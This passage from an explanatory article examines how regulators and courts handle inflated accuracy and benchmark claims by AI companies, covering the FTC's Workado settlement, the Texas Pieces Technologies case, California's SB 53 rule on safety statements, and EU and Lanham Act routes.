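
Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate without enough evidence for the claim. In April 2025, the FTC announced that independent testing had found the detector to be 53% accurate on general text, about as good as tossing a coin. According to the FTC, the company had said that it developed the detector on a wide range of material, but the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

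The settlement required Workado to have reliable evidence for future accuracy claims, keep that evidence, and notify customers. It didn't include a fine. As with many FTC settlements, the order matters mainly because breaking it can lead to penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

The Texas case involved a much smaller error rate, which is harder to check. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises patients' records for hospitals, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement and said the company's figures were probably inaccurate. He did not publish a measured rate for comparison, and Pieces denied wrongdoing.

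By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to support its claim with 95% confidence. An outsider who checked 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors could have ruled out only rates above 0.3%, 300 times the advertised rate. Hospitals had little chance of testing such a claim themselves.

The settlement didn't include a fine either. Whenever Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims. Reuel and colleagues rarely found the settings behind a score, so most developers' launch tables would probably not meet that disclosure standard.

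### False statements about safety

SB 53 adds a rule specifically for safety claims. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

The rule exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest miscount, such as the missing survey answer that METR found in Anthropic's risk report, would probably be exempt. So would many judgements about thresholds, because reasonable experts can read the same evidence differently. The rule doesn't apply to a coding score unless it relates to catastrophic risk.

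In the EU, developers that give the AI Office incomplete or misleading information face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Separate EU rules on advertising to consumers let national authorities and courts demand evidence for factual claims, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the company can't provide that evidence.

According to MultiState's summary of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, only the state's attorney general can bring a case under them, so customers can't enforce them themselves.

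### Could a benchmark score lead to a case?

No frontier developer appears to have faced an FTC or state case over an inflated benchmark score. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, but Axios described the investigation's subject as AI safety.

One reason may be that the documented gaps rarely involve invented numbers. OpenAI's 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 came from a real run, and as far as anyone knows, so did its early 25% for o3 on FrontierMath. A regulator would have to show that the scores misled customers, for instance into thinking the model on sale would do as well, and that this affected their decisions. The developer could point to a footnote or a label, as Meta could with its "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick. The FTC generally holds that a headline claim can be misleading even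 if the fine print corrects it, but professional buyers may be harder to mislead than ordinary consumers.

The Workado settlement suggests how such a case might work. Workado's detector was trained on academic writing and may well do much better on it, yet the FTC objected because Workado sold it for text of all kinds. A model's score in a special harness could mislead customers in the same way if the developer presents it as the performance they will get. But a settlement doesn't bind courts in other cases, and a gap of six or eight points on a software benchmark is much smaller than Workado's gap between 98% and 53%.

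Rival companies can also sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law, over false advertising that harms their business. A competitor has the money and the motive to repeat a test, but it would have to be confident about its own launch table, since the other side could examine that too.

The law therefore gives several parties ways to challenge a published score, but doesn't require any of them to repeat the test. The AI Office can run a model if it suspects a breach or a systemic risk, and the FTC can demand a company's evidence. An Illinois auditor will check compliance with a safety law, but that law doesn't regulate coding scores. Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and others re-run benchmarks by choice, mostly without a legal right to the settings needed to do it properly.
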